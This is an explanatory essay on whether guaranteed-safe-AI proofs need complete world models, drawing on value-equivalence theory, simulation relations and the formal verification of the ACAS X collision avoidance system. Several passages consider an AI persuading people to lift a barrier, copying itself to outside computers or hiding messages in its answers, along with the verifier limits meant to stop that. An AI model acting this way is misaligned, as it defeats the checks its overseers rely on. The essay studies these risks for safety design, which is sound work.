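Skalse answered that what the model must predict depends on the specification, and gave three examples. Cryptographers don't need to predict a protocol's users to prove, under certain assumptions, that nobody can break it. Programmers don't need to predict a program's inputs to prove that it will finish within a fixed amount of time and memory. Engineers don't need to model everything about the earth's climate to prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given magnitude. Skalse accepted that more ambitious specifications might need more detailed models, but saw no good reason to think that every interesting safety proof needs a complete one.

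### Does "could depend on anything" mean "must be predicted"?

In all three examples, the proof covers a range of possibilities, so nobody has to predict which will occur. The same approach can work for an agent. Suppose the warehouse's lorries cross a bridge one at a time, and the bridge can carry 40 tonnes. The weight of the other traffic could depend on almost anything, including the weather, petrol prices and events at the stadium. But if a barrier lets only cars into the other lane, and a full lane of cars weighs at most 15 tonnes, the model can show that any lorry of up to 25 tonnes is safe to cross without predicting the traffic.

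So the mediation argument does not hold as stated, because a safety variable can depend on everything in the world and still stay within limits that are easy to establish.

The drawback of the simple model is that it blocks some safe crossings. A 30-tonne lorry would almost certainly be safe at three in the morning, but the model can't clear it without a traffic forecast, which depends on the weather, the petrol and the stadium. The critic is right about this lorry. The operator can tolerate the false alarms if most of the warehouse's loads weigh less than 25 tonnes, but if most weigh 30, somebody has to build the forecast or find another bridge.

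The problem is more serious if the agent can change the limits. If it can persuade an attendant to raise the barrier, a lorry can enter the car lane and the 15-tonne figure is wrong. The model then has to include the barrier, the attendant and anyone else who could get it open. For an open-ended agent, this probably brings back most of the difficulty of modelling the whole world. The model doesn't have to predict how much traffic there will be, but it has to be good enough to show that nothing the agent does could push the traffic past the limit.

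A yes-or-no question can also be as hard to answer as a detailed one. For example, predicting whether an even number of vehicles will cross the bridge tomorrow requires an exact count, because a single extra car changes the answer. The critic's lower-case text is similar, because nearly every detail of a paper still affects what comes next. Predicting whether the bridge will hold is easier because it has a margin, so a few extra cars usually make no difference. Engineers can often build in such a margin, but a rule against changing the result of a close election would not have one.

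### What ordinary tools can already check

The critic did not dispute the three examples, but pointed out that engineers can already check such things with conventional tools like software analysis and bridge design. The critic wanted to know whether engineers could use a purpose-built world model to check anything interesting that they can't check with those tools. The critic thought a readable model as capable as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, wouldn't help. The model would have to be smarter or have very different abilities, and the critic couldn't imagine a plausible case in which it greatly extended what people can check without being smart itself.

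This objection is separate from the one about mediation and compatible with the narrowing reply. Small models may be enough for narrow predicates but still not be worth much if people could already check those predicates without them.

Skalse agreed that a model like GPT-3 would not be much use for safety proofs, because its abilities are wide but shallow and people would mostly need abilities that are "narrow but deep". One suggestion was a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Nobody had such a model, so it is only an example of what might lie between a model of a bridge and a model of the whole world. Skalse also argued that since engineers can leave out most of the world in small cases, they should be able to do so in medium or large ones. That may be true of a bigger bridge, but it is less clear for an agent with more kinds of action,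 because each new kind is another way to get past the barrier.

Skalse also proposed rules for the AI itself: it never copies itself to an external computer, never communicates outside a trusted channel and never tampers with a certain sensor. These rules look more useful for an open-ended agent than the bridge example does, and checking them requires a model of computers and networks but not of the economy. But people act on what the AI tells them through the trusted channel, so a proof that it uses no other channel does not show that its advice is harmless.

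Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, partly answers this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier could require a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice would carry at most one bit of information, which leaves little room for a hidden message. This works for a problem with a single solution, but a request for a delivery schedule has thousands of acceptable answers. Ammann would allow a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry, though each loosening gives the AI more influence.

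### Sound but not exact

The critic in the forum exchange also thought that caution "doesn't seem to buy much". For example, if a model can't tell safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw, a cautious checker has to block all code. On this view, most of the work is building a model that predicts well.

Ammann argues that the model has to be sound but does not have to be exact. Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. This is true whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49, and the builders can establish it without complete data about the starting conditions. The prediction is enough to show that the equipment is safe if it fails at 80, but not if it fails at 45, so a sound model is enough only when the limit it predicts is below the dangerous temperature.

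One of Ammann's examples illustrates adequacy-for-purpose rather than soundness. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, and the developers replaced it with a simplified version that used three extra springs. Ammann considers this good enough for the robot's purpose, which was to win games against people, but she notes that the springs have no certified limit on their error. The robot can still win after losing a few points to a bad approximation, but the same kind of mistake could invalidate a safety proof.

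Ammann's example from biology supports the argument better. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she argues, it is enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair could let the virus in. She was replying to critics who had claimed that predicting how dangerous a virus is would take a molecular-level simulation of an entire body, which is impossible. Each of her calculations covers a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius, and 10 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones would require 30,000 of them. The check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

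Ammann admits that a full system built on this idea is beyond current capabilities. The system would also have to account correctly for how viruses enter cells. Some viruses use one protein to attach to a cell and another to fuse with it, so a check that considers one viral protein at a time might approve both. Blocking every protein that attaches would fix this but would cause more false alarms. Even so, the example answers part of the critic's challenge, because it is neither a conventional engineering check nor a model of everything.

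Looking only a short way ahead also reduces what the model has to predict. Ammann describes a design with two controllers, an advanced one and a simple, trusted one. The verifier checks only that after the next two steps the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second might need 40 metres to stop. If each step lasts half a second, the car covers 20 metres in two steps, so the verifier can let the advanced controller hold that speed whenever the road is clear for more than 60 metres, whatever the car's destination.

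This design needs a safe fallback. A car can brake, but an agent usually can't undo publishing a file or sending money. The verifier would have to either block every irreversible action or predict its consequences, and predicting them would require the long-range model that the design was meant to avoid.

### Whether useful approximations exist

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and declined an offer to be a co-author. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he called it "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous" sound over-approximations are feasible. A vacuous over-approximation allows so many possible outcomes that no useful action can be shown to be safe. He doubts that anyone can find true limits for the systems that matter that are also narrow enough to be useful, but he doesn't dispute the logic of Ammann's defence.

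This claim is too strong if it is about every system, because the braking proof is sound and lets cars drive. But neither Ammann nor the paper gives a counterexample for an open-ended agent. Another commenter asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which an agent that talks to people would seem to need.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that monitoring an AI for signs that the model is wrong is an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if people had a real guarantee. That doesn't follow, because a guarantee can depend on the model being right, just as a proof that a car's brakes work can depend on the road being free of ice. Hatfield-Dodds does have a point about the word "guaranteed", which suggests a promise about the world.

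His other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He concedes that these are often different advocates, but Ammann's essay contains some of both arguments. She has in mind AI that could manipulate people, copy itself or do its own research, and she also writes that the approach suits domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, her co-author Ben Goldhaber likewise describes the result as a measure of how safe an AI is "in a specific narrow area".

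The two positions are consistent if a very capable AI does a narrow job. If it can only adjust generators, a model of the grid may be enough, however clever the AI is. But then most of the safety comes from limiting its actions, as in the domains ARIA preferred. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and that securing power, water and computer systems would reduce the damage that other AIs or people could do. Such protection against open-ended agents would be valuable, but it would not check their actions.

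Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and wrote that he would love to see a demonstration project "and perhaps lose my bet". A proof for a working power grid would be strong evidence that useful approximations exist for real systems. Addressing his complaint about scope would require a separate demonstration, on an agent whose actions nobody had listed in advance.

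## All actions and all questions: what must be correct

Skalse and the forum critic argued mostly from examples, such as bridges and earthquakes, which can't show how much of a model has to be right in general. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which AI agents learn from rewards by trial and error, have studied a closely related question mathematically. Their results support the collapse argument if people need to answer every question using the model. With enough kinds of action, needing an exact answer to even one safety question can be enough for the collapse. If people will accept false alarms, the narrowing reply is much stronger.

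### When two models are equivalent

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked when the difference between two models matters to an agent that plans with them. A model in their sense consists of the reward for each action in each state and the probability of every possible next state. They compare models by means of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. One function might give the number of litres in a tank, and another might be 1 if a lorry is in Leeds and 0 if it is anywhere else. For a policy π and a function *v*, a model gives each state *s* the number

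*T*_π *v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + γ *v*(*S*′)],

where *A* is the action that the policy picks, *r*(*s*, *A*) is the reward, *S*′ is the next state and E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. This calculation is a Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for all of them.

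The policies correspond to the actions in the collapse argument, and the functions to the questions. Suppose the only function is the one about Leeds. Two models with the same rewards are then equivalent if they agree on the chance that the lorry will be in Leeds after the next step, even if they disagree about whether it will otherwise be in York or Hull.

Adding policies or functions can only rule models out. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. For each state, there is a function that is 1 in that state and 0 in all the others, and its average after an action is the probability of reaching that state. So a model that gets all these averages right has every transition probability right. This is the collapse argument stated as a theorem, with "every function of the state" in place of "every consequence".

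### Ten states and four actions

Suppose the world has 10 states, the agent has 4 actions, and the rewards are known. For each of the 40 pairs of a state and an action, a model gives 10 probabilities, one for each possible next state. These add up to 1, so 9 of them determine the tenth, and the model has 40 × 9 = 360 free numbers.

Now suppose the model has to give the right average for one function under every action. The function must not be constant, because every model gets the average of a constant right. This adds one equation for each pair, so it removes 40 free numbers and leaves 320. Another function removes another 40, unless it is a combination of a constant and the functions already in use. Nine suitable functions leave nothing free. (The count assumes that no transition in the true model has probability zero. Zeros can fix more numbers, because probabilities can't be negative.)

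Grimm and colleagues also prove a general upper limit on the remaining freedom, but it is too loose to show this. For *m* suitable policies and *k* suitable functions, the limit is |*S*|(|*S*||*A*| − *mk*), where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. Here the limit is 10 × (40 − 4) = 360, the same as if the function had removed no freedom. The formula starts from 400 numbers because it leaves out the requirement that probabilities add up to 1.

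A model can therefore be correct on one question about the next step, for every action, while eight-ninths of its numbers remain unconstrained. This gives some support to the narrowing reply, although the question covers only one step.

### Right about the reward, wrong about the rest

Grimm and colleagues use a three-state world to show that this freedom can be useful. The agent gets a reward whenever it lands in the first state. From there, action *a* keeps it in the first state with probability 0.6 and action *b* with probability 0.4, so *a* is better. But the model is too simple to represent *a* correctly, because it must give the first and third states the same probability.

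Modellers would usually choose the probabilities that make the observed transitions most likely. Here, that gives a chance of staying of 0.3 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, so the agent picks the worse action. If they instead fit only the chance of staying, the model has 0.5 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, and the agent picks the better one. In experiments on simple games, a navigation task and a pole-balancing task, models fitted this way generally led to better decisions than conventional ones, especially when the researchers limited how complex the models could be. This is good evidence for the adequacy-for-purpose view.

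A model that closely fits one purpose can be less safe for another than a model with no particular purpose. In the same example, the model that picks the right action gives *a* zero chance of leading to the second state, when the true chance is 0.4. This error is harmless as long as nobody cares about the second state. If the second state were a violation, a safety check using this model would pass an action that causes a violation 40 per cent of the time.

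### One question under every policy

An agent usually needs to predict how much reward a policy will earn in the long run, not the averages of arbitrary functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that a model give the right value for each policy, meaning its expected total reward from each state, with later rewards discounted. Many different models can meet this requirement, even when it covers all policies. An agent that plans perfectly with any one of them finds a policy that is also optimal in the real world.

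An experiment tested this in a simulated building with four rooms, where the agent can move up, down, left or right. One of the resulting models allowed diagonal moves, which are impossible in the building. Its errors balanced out, so it still gave the right value for every policy.

Their result on irrelevant features is closer to the safety question. Suppose each state has two parts, *x* and *y*, and the values of the policies under consideration depend only on *x*. A model can then be wrong about how *y* changes and still get all those values right. The proof uses a model in which *y* moves to the same fixed setting at every step, whatever it does in reality. For an agent that plays a video game, *y* might be the background of the image.

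This applies to safety if the agent's "reward" is 1 when a violation happens and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy is then its chance of causing a violation, with later violations counting for less. A model can predict this value correctly for every policy without being the true model, so covering every action does not by itself make the model correct about the whole world.

The condition on *y* is demanding, though, because a feature that is irrelevant to most policies can matter a great deal to one that responds to it. For example, if an agent acts differently when the background is blue, the background affects what happens next.

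Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, asked when the values an agent has learned for its actions are enough to work out the transition probabilities. In worlds with chance events, values for as many goals as there are states are generally enough, provided the goals differ enough from each other. With only one reward function, even the values for all policies and all discount factors do not determine the probabilities in some worlds, and such worlds exist for every number of states from four up.

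In a world without chance events, however, almost any single reward function is enough, because it gives every state a slightly different value, which identifies the state. But a safety predicate is an unusual reward function because it has only two values. Letcher and colleagues describe a maze with a reward at one goal, where all places equally far from the goal have the same value. A model could confuse two of these places and still have every value right. A yes-or-no safety question is likely to produce many ties like these.

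Their experiments suggest that ties may matter less in physical systems. They trained an agent to move a simulated arm with two joints, using only four goals, all about the position of the fingertip. The model they worked out from the agent's values was also accurate about how fast the joints turn, and good enough to plan movements that reach a chosen speed. The speed of a joint affects where the fingertip will be a moment later, so an agent can't predict position well without it. The forum critic's point about intermediate variables seems to be right here.

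### From the next step to every sequence

A checker has to predict violations after whole sequences of actions. This can require much more than predicting the next step, and exactly how much can be worked out.

Suppose that once a violation happens, the world stays in a violated state. Let *b* be the function that is 1 in violated states and 0 in all others. For each action *a*, let *P*ₐ be the operation that averages a function over the states that could follow *a*, weighted by their true probabilities. Then *P*ₐ*b* is the chance, from each starting state, that the world is in a violated state after *a*. Similarly, *P*ₐ*P*_c*b* is the chance after *a* and then another action *c*, and so on for longer sequences.

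Take a model with the same states, and let *Q*ₐ be the same operation with the model's probabilities. Suppose the model exactly predicts the chance of a violation from every state and for every sequence of actions fixed in advance.

1. The model is exact for *c* alone, so *Q*_c*b* = *P*_c*b*. Call this function *f*.
2. The model is also exact for *a* followed by *c*, so *Q*ₐ*Q*_c*b* = *P*ₐ*P*_c*b*.
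3. Replacing both *Q*_c*b* and *P*_c*b* by *f* gives *Q*ₐ*f* = *P*ₐ*f*.

So the model must give the right average for *f* after every action, even though *f* is not one of the questions asked. The same reasoning applies to longer sequences, to sums and multiples of these functions, and to the constant function, whose average is always right. All the functions obtained this way form the span. A model is exact if and only if it agrees with the truth on the whole span.

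If the span contains every function of the state, it contains, for each state, the function that picks out that state alone. The model must then have every transition probability right, even to answer a single safety question.

A full span is sufficient for this but not necessary. Suppose every action in every state led directly to a single violated state. The span would contain only combinations of *b* and the constant, however many states there were. But an exact model would have to assign probability 1 to a violation every time, so it would have no freedom.

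In a small world, anyone who knows the true probabilities can find the span with a simple procedure. They start with *b* and the constant, apply every action to each function, and keep any result that is not a combination of the functions they already have. They stop when a round adds nothing new, which must happen eventually because there cannot be more independent functions than states. *On the Linear Belief Compression of POMDPs* (2015) describes the same procedure starting from the reward. The procedure comes from Pascal Poupart's work on shrinking models of worlds that an agent can only partly observe. In *Value-Directed Compression of POMDPs* (2002), Poupart and Boutilier found that a smaller model does not lead to worse decisions if it still predicts expected future reward accurately. But the procedure can shrink a model without loss only if it stops before the span includes every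 function.

### A valve and a lamp

A hypothetical plant has a valve that is open or closed and a lamp that is red or green, which gives four safe states. An agent can turn the valve, switch the lamp or run the pump. Running the pump with the valve closed bursts a pipe and puts the plant in a fifth state, a permanent violation. Running it with the valve open has no relevant effect.

The table gives the chance of being in the violated state after some short sequences.

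| Sequence | Open, red | Open, green | Closed, red | Closed, green | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pump | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn valve, then pump | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Turning the valve and then pumping adds nothing to the span, because its row equals the constant 1 plus the "no action" row minus the "pump" row. Switching the lamp at any point changes nothing either. The span therefore has dimension 3, spanned by the constant, "no action" and "pump" rows, while the space of all functions on the five states has dimension 5. An exact model must be right about the valve and the pump but can be wrong about the lamp.

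The model can be wrong about the lamp in 10 of the 12 pairs of a safe state and an action. The other two pairs, running the pump with the valve closed and the lamp either red or green, lead to the violation, so the model must predict that. In the 10, the model can assign any probability to the lamp being red afterwards. For example, the lamp in the model might not respond to its switch, or might turn red whenever someone turns the valve, and every prediction about the pipe would still be right.

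### Adding a trigger

The agent now gets a fourth action, a trigger that causes a violation if the lamp is red and does nothing if it is green. The chance of a violation after the trigger is 1 in both red states and 0 in both green states. No combination of the earlier functions distinguishes red from green, so the dimension rises to 4.

Running the pump and then pulling the trigger raises it to 5. This sequence is safe only if the valve is open and the lamp is green. The lamp's colour matters only when the valve is open, because with the valve closed the pump bursts the pipe before the trigger is pulled. In each of the other four functions, the difference between red and green is the same whether the valve is open or closed, so no combination of them can produce this one.

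With one extra action, the span now contains every function, and none of the 10 free numbers remain. An exact model has to be right about what the switch does to the lamp, and also about whether turning the valve or running the pump affects the lamp.

An open-ended agent can probably make its own triggers. If it can see the lamp and work the pump, it can write a program that runs the pump with the valve closed whenever the lamp is red. Whether it is safe to start that program then depends on the lamp. Similarly, the agent could write a program that bursts the pipe if a lake is more than 30 metres deep.

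Any agent that can cause a violation and can find out a fact about the world can make the violation depend on that fact. If the model has to predict violations exactly, the collapse argument therefore works for nearly everything the agent can observe. This is a serious problem for one version of the narrowing reply, which said that a bet on the lake doesn't affect safety, so the collapse argument works only if every feature of the world makes some action unsafe.

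### Refusing the trigger

A checker doesn't have to predict exactly, however. It can refuse the trigger every time without knowing the colour of the lamp.

One possible model has only three states: open, closed and violated. In this model, the valve and the pump work as they do in the plant, and switching the lamp does nothing. From either safe state, the trigger may cause a violation or change nothing, and the model gives no probabilities for the two outcomes. The model is a sound over-approximation, so it misses no violations. The checker's refusal of the trigger is correct in the two plant states where the lamp is red and a false alarm in the two where it is green.

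The same approach works for the program about the lake. The program contains an instruction to burst the pipe, so the checker can block it without knowing how deep the lake is. Few useful programs need such an instruction, so this false alarm does little harm. It would do more harm if the trigger were also the only way to drain the tank, because the builders would then have to put the lamp back into the model or do without drainage.

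The checker also has to recognise the trigger. The three-state model is sound only if the lamp can't affect the pipe in any other way. Suppose the red lamp runs hot and sometimes makes the valve close. The model would still show the valve as open, the checker would allow the pump, and the pipe would burst. To leave the lamp out safely, the builders therefore have to know that no action other than the trigger lets its colour cause a violation, though they don't have to know when it will be red.

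This is easier than predicting the lamp, and engineers can sometimes arrange it, for example by mounting the lamp far from the valve. But as with the barrier on the bridge, an agent that can move the lamp or rewire the plant could undo this arrangement.

### When safety carries over

Computer scientists use a simulation relation to show that a simpler model is sound. The relation gives each state of the real system one or more partners in the model. For safety, it has to meet three conditions:

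1. Every state in which the real system can start has a partner in which the model can start.
2. If an action can take the real system from *s* to *s*′, then from any partner of *s* the same action can take the model to some partner of *s*′.
3. Every partner of a violated state is also a violated state.

If these conditions hold and the model can't reach a violation, neither can the real system. Suppose the real system did reach one, passing through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. By the first condition, the model can start in a partner of *s*₀. By the second, each time the real system moves to a new state, the model can move to a partner of that state. The model can therefore reach a partner of *s*ₙ, which by the third condition is also a violation. This contradicts the assumption that the model can't reach one.

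The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it also covers an agent that looks at the lamp before each step. In the plant, the partner of a safe state is the position of the valve, so "open, red" and "open, green" both have the partner "open". The conditions hold even with the trigger, because the model allows for both results the trigger can have.

*Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015) explains what such a relation implies in general. The model can do everything the real system can do, and possibly more. In a bisimulation, the relation works in both directions, so the real system can also do everything the model can. The two then behave in exactly the same way, judged only by what the relation requires partners to have in common.

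This is much harder to achieve. If the only visible difference between states is whether there has been a violation, the three-state model of the plant without the trigger is a bisimulation. It stops being one when the trigger is added, because the model then allows a violation from "open" that can't happen in the real plant while the lamp is green. Any two safe states now respond differently to the pump or the trigger, so a model that matches the plant in both directions needs all five states. To answer questions about the lamp's colour as well, the model needs five states even without the trigger.

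In return, a bisimulation preserves the answers to many more questions. For example, it can show whether the agent can still do something useful, which an over-approximation can't. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) notes a similar trade-off in probabilistic systems, where a model that only has to match in one direction can be simpler and easier to analyse, but only some of its properties carry over to the detailed system.

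Physical quantities such as water levels rarely match exactly, so engineers also use approximate versions. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) deals with systems that combine continuous motion with the steps of a computer program. It proves that if two systems match to within a distance ε, every state that one can reach lies within ε of a state that the other can reach. So if the model always stays more than ε away from any unsafe state, the real system is safe. Suppose a model of a tank is accurate to 5 centimetres and the tank overflows at 2 metres. If the water in the model never rises above 1.80 metres, the real tank can't overflow. If it rises to 1.97 metres, we can't tell from the model whether the real tank could overflow.

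### Narrow questions that need large models

A narrower question never needs more information about the world than a wider one that includes it. But Talvitie and Singh (2014), in *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model*, found that a model for the narrower question isn't always simpler, or even easier to learn.

One of their examples is Three Card Monte, a street game in which a dealer shows the player where the ace is, turns the cards face down and repeatedly swaps two of them. To win, the player only has to keep track of the ace. A model that does this needs three states, one for each position, and updates after each swap. But the usual kind of model predicts everything that might happen next, including which cards the dealer will swap. It would still have to predict the swaps if it left out the crowd and the weather. In their experiments,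 the dealer favoured the swaps used least often so far, so a full model would have had to count how often each swap had been made since the start of the game.

The same thing happens with a ball that bounces back and forth along a strip of 10 pixels. Suppose the task is only to predict whether the ball will be on a certain pixel at the next step. Even if a standard model covers only that pixel and its two neighbours, it needs 18 hidden states, because it has to predict when the ball will come back. A model that uses observations of the ball's return instead of predicting it needs only three, however long the strip is.

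Waiting is less useful to a safety checker than to the card player. The three-state card model works because the player sees every swap before betting. Suppose an agent instead asks for approval to watch one more swap and then bet on the middle card, where the ace is now. The checker can soundly account for every possible swap without predicting the dealer. But one swap would move the ace to the left, another would move it to the right and the third would leave it in the middle, so the checker can't approve the bet. It can wait and check the bet after the swap, as long as the agent can stop safely between steps, or it can use a model of the dealer.

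Talvitie and Singh also prove that a model limited to certain predictions can be far more complex than a full one. For example, suppose a pump is either sound or worn, and its sensor is sometimes wrong. A full model needs only two hidden states. But each new reading changes the probability that the pump is worn, so a model with a separate state for each possible value of that probability could need infinitely many states. They note that this comes from how they represent predictions and is not a fundamental barrier. A checker could round the probability up to one of a few levels, which would keep it cautious but cause more false alarms.

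Limiting the actions can also make a model much smaller. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model of the environment needs infinitely many states to cover every possible interaction, but only finitely many to cover the interactions that happen with a particular controller. This helps people who know what the controller will do. A checker for an open-ended agent can't rely on this, because the agent may later try interactions that the model leaves out.

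## Aircraft collision avoidance: every manoeuvre, one kind of accident

When two aircraft are about to collide, the pilots could fly the next minute in infinitely many ways. Computer scientists have nevertheless proved that certain instructions to one pilot prevent the collision however that pilot carries them out. Their model contains little more than the aircraft's positions and speeds. This proof is probably the best example of the narrowing reply working on a real safety-critical system.

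The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision avoidance equipment that large airliners have to carry. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as the last layer of protection, most active in the final minute before a collision. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and gives the pilot an instruction, called an advisory, such as "Climb" or "Do Not Descend". It chooses the advisory from a huge table of scores. The designers computed the table using a model in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot takes a random time to respond, and they balanced the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

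An advisory with the best average score can still lead to a collision. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore checks the table against a second model, which has no probabilities.

### The forbidden volume

The safety predicate is about one other aircraft, the intruder. The predicate is false if the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the pilot's own aircraft, so the forbidden volume is shaped like a hockey puck.

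In the simplest version, the two aircraft fly straight towards each other. Let *r* be the horizontal distance between them, *c* the speed at which it shrinks and *h* the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft. Let *v* be the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft relative to the intruder, and *a* its vertical acceleration. The equations of motion are

*r*′ = −*c*, *h*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a*,

where the dash means the rate of change. The closing speed *c* is constant, but the pilot can vary *a*.

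Encounters at an angle reduce to the same equations with a smaller puck. For example, if the intruder's straight path would pass 300 feet to one side, the puck's half-width along that path is √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet.

ACAS X has 16 advisories for an encounter with one intruder, plus a message that no action is needed. Each advisory sets a minimum or maximum vertical speed. "Climb 1,500" means a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and "Do Not Climb" means a vertical speed of zero or less. In the model, the pilot starts to comply within a known delay and then accelerates towards the permitted range at a quarter of gravity or more. The pilot may climb faster than the minimum or change acceleration during the manoeuvre.

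### One proof for every way of climbing

Suppose the advisory is to climb at a speed of at least *u*, the aircraft is not yet climbing that fast, and the pilot responds at once.

1. Find the laziest climb that still complies. With *A* for the minimum acceleration, the aircraft has risen *vt* + *At*²/2 after *t* seconds, until it reaches the speed *u*. From then on its height is *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*A*).
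2. On any other flight that complies, the vertical speed is at least as great at every moment. The aircraft is therefore always at or above the laziest path.
3. The closing speed determines when the intruder is within 500 feet horizontally.
4. If the laziest path is more than 100 feet above the intruder throughout that time, so is every other path that complies.

Nobody has to predict which path the pilot will fly. Jeannin and colleagues call the set of intruder positions that pass this test the advisory's "safe region". They checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about systems that mix continuous motion with separate decisions. The proof also covers any number of advisory changes, provided each new advisory is safe when ACAS X issues it.

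For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 800 feet per second. One pilot receives the advisory "Climb 1,500", meaning 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the aircraft climbs as slowly as the advisory allows, it takes about 3 seconds to reach that rate and has climbed 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is provably safe if the aircraft start more than about 5,000 feet apart.

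Now suppose the pilot takes 3 seconds to respond and may meanwhile accelerate downwards at up to a third of gravity. The lowest possible path dips before it rises, and takes about 17 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder. The aircraft must now start about 14,000 feet apart. Because the model leaves out the pilot's psychology, it allows for dives that few pilots would make without a reason, so many of the failures on this stricter test are false alarms.

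### Checking 648 billion states

The safe regions are formulas, so a computer can check an advisory with simple arithmetic instead of simulating flights. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) compared these regions with a development version of the real table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. Each point is a combination of distances, speeds, directions and the previous advisory.

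The team counted a point as a failure, or counterexample, if the table's advisory was not provably safe but another advisory would have been. With a 3-second delay, about 15.2 billion points failed, or 2.3 per cent. The other 97.7 per cent were not all safe, because they included points where no advisory passed the test, such as when two aircraft are already about to hit each other.

For this test, the 2016 paper considered only the roughly 196 billion states in which the previous message was that no action was necessary. Depending on the assumptions about the pilot, 14.8 to 15.5 billion of these failed (nearly 8 per cent), and another 10.4 to 13.5 billion had no provably safe advisory.

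Some failures revealed real faults. In one, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, is descending at the same rate. If both carry on, they reach the same height while still far apart horizontally, and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass each other. But the table's advisory is "Do Not Climb". A pilot who obeyed would level off, and the intruder would pass within 67 feet vertically. The team traced the fault mainly to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would pass each other, and the designers began working to improve that estimate.

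The comparison left gaps between grid points, where ACAS X combines the scores of the surrounding points and can choose an advisory that is not the best at any of them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The theorem about the safe regions covers infinitely many flights, but nobody had proved that the table's advisories always stay inside those regions.

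### What the model leaves out

The equations do not include weather, flight plans or what either pilot is thinking. They rely on assumptions instead, and some of these are more cautious than others.

| Left out | What replaces it | When the replacement fails |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's state of mind | A maximum delay, limited acceleration during it and a minimum response afterwards | The pilot ignores the advisory or does the opposite |
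| Weather | The same limits on vertical acceleration, and a constant closing speed | A gust pushes the aircraft outside the limits or changes the closing speed |
| The intruder's intentions | A straight path at constant speed | The intruder turns, climbs or levels off |
| Sensor errors | Exact knowledge of positions and speeds | A reported height is wrong |

The model can safely leave out the pilot's psychology as long as the limits hold, because the proof covers everything the pilot might do within them. Whether the pilot is startled or calm makes no difference if the response comes in time. The intruder's intentions do matter, because the first model replaces them with a single prediction. If the intruder accelerates upwards at only a sixteenth of gravity, it gains 100 feet in 10 seconds, which is the whole vertical margin.

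In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer replace that prediction with a range of possible manoeuvres. They treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre within known limits, and prove that from certain regions the pilot can always avoid it. The proof requires knowing those limits, but not why the intruder manoeuvres. They point out that no such guarantee is possible if the intruder is strictly more manoeuvrable than the pilot's aircraft.

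Pilots do not always comply with advisories, and people have died as a result. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory, and two aircraft collided. A proof that assumes the pilot complies would still have been valid, but it would not have prevented the collision. To cover such a case, the model would have to let the pilot do the opposite of the advisory, and then hardly any advisory would pass the safety check.

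### Safe for now, with a way out

The ACAS X designers told the team that the first safe regions were too strict. A region had to guarantee safety even if the pilot followed the same advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it if necessary. Many of the billions of failures were therefore false alarms.

Jeannin and colleagues responded by defining an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. To check this, they calculate the lowest and highest paths the aircraft could take before the pilot acts on a second advisory. The first advisory passes if there is no violation in that time and if either the strongest climb from the end of the lowest path or the strongest descent from the end of the highest could still keep the aircraft safe.

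The weaker requirement needs an extra assumption. In the original proof the pilot could climb as hard as the aircraft allowed, since climbing faster only increased the separation. But a pilot who climbs too far may no longer be able to get below the intruder if the next advisory is to descend. The new proof therefore needs an upper limit on acceleration, typically half that of gravity, and another on vertical speed.

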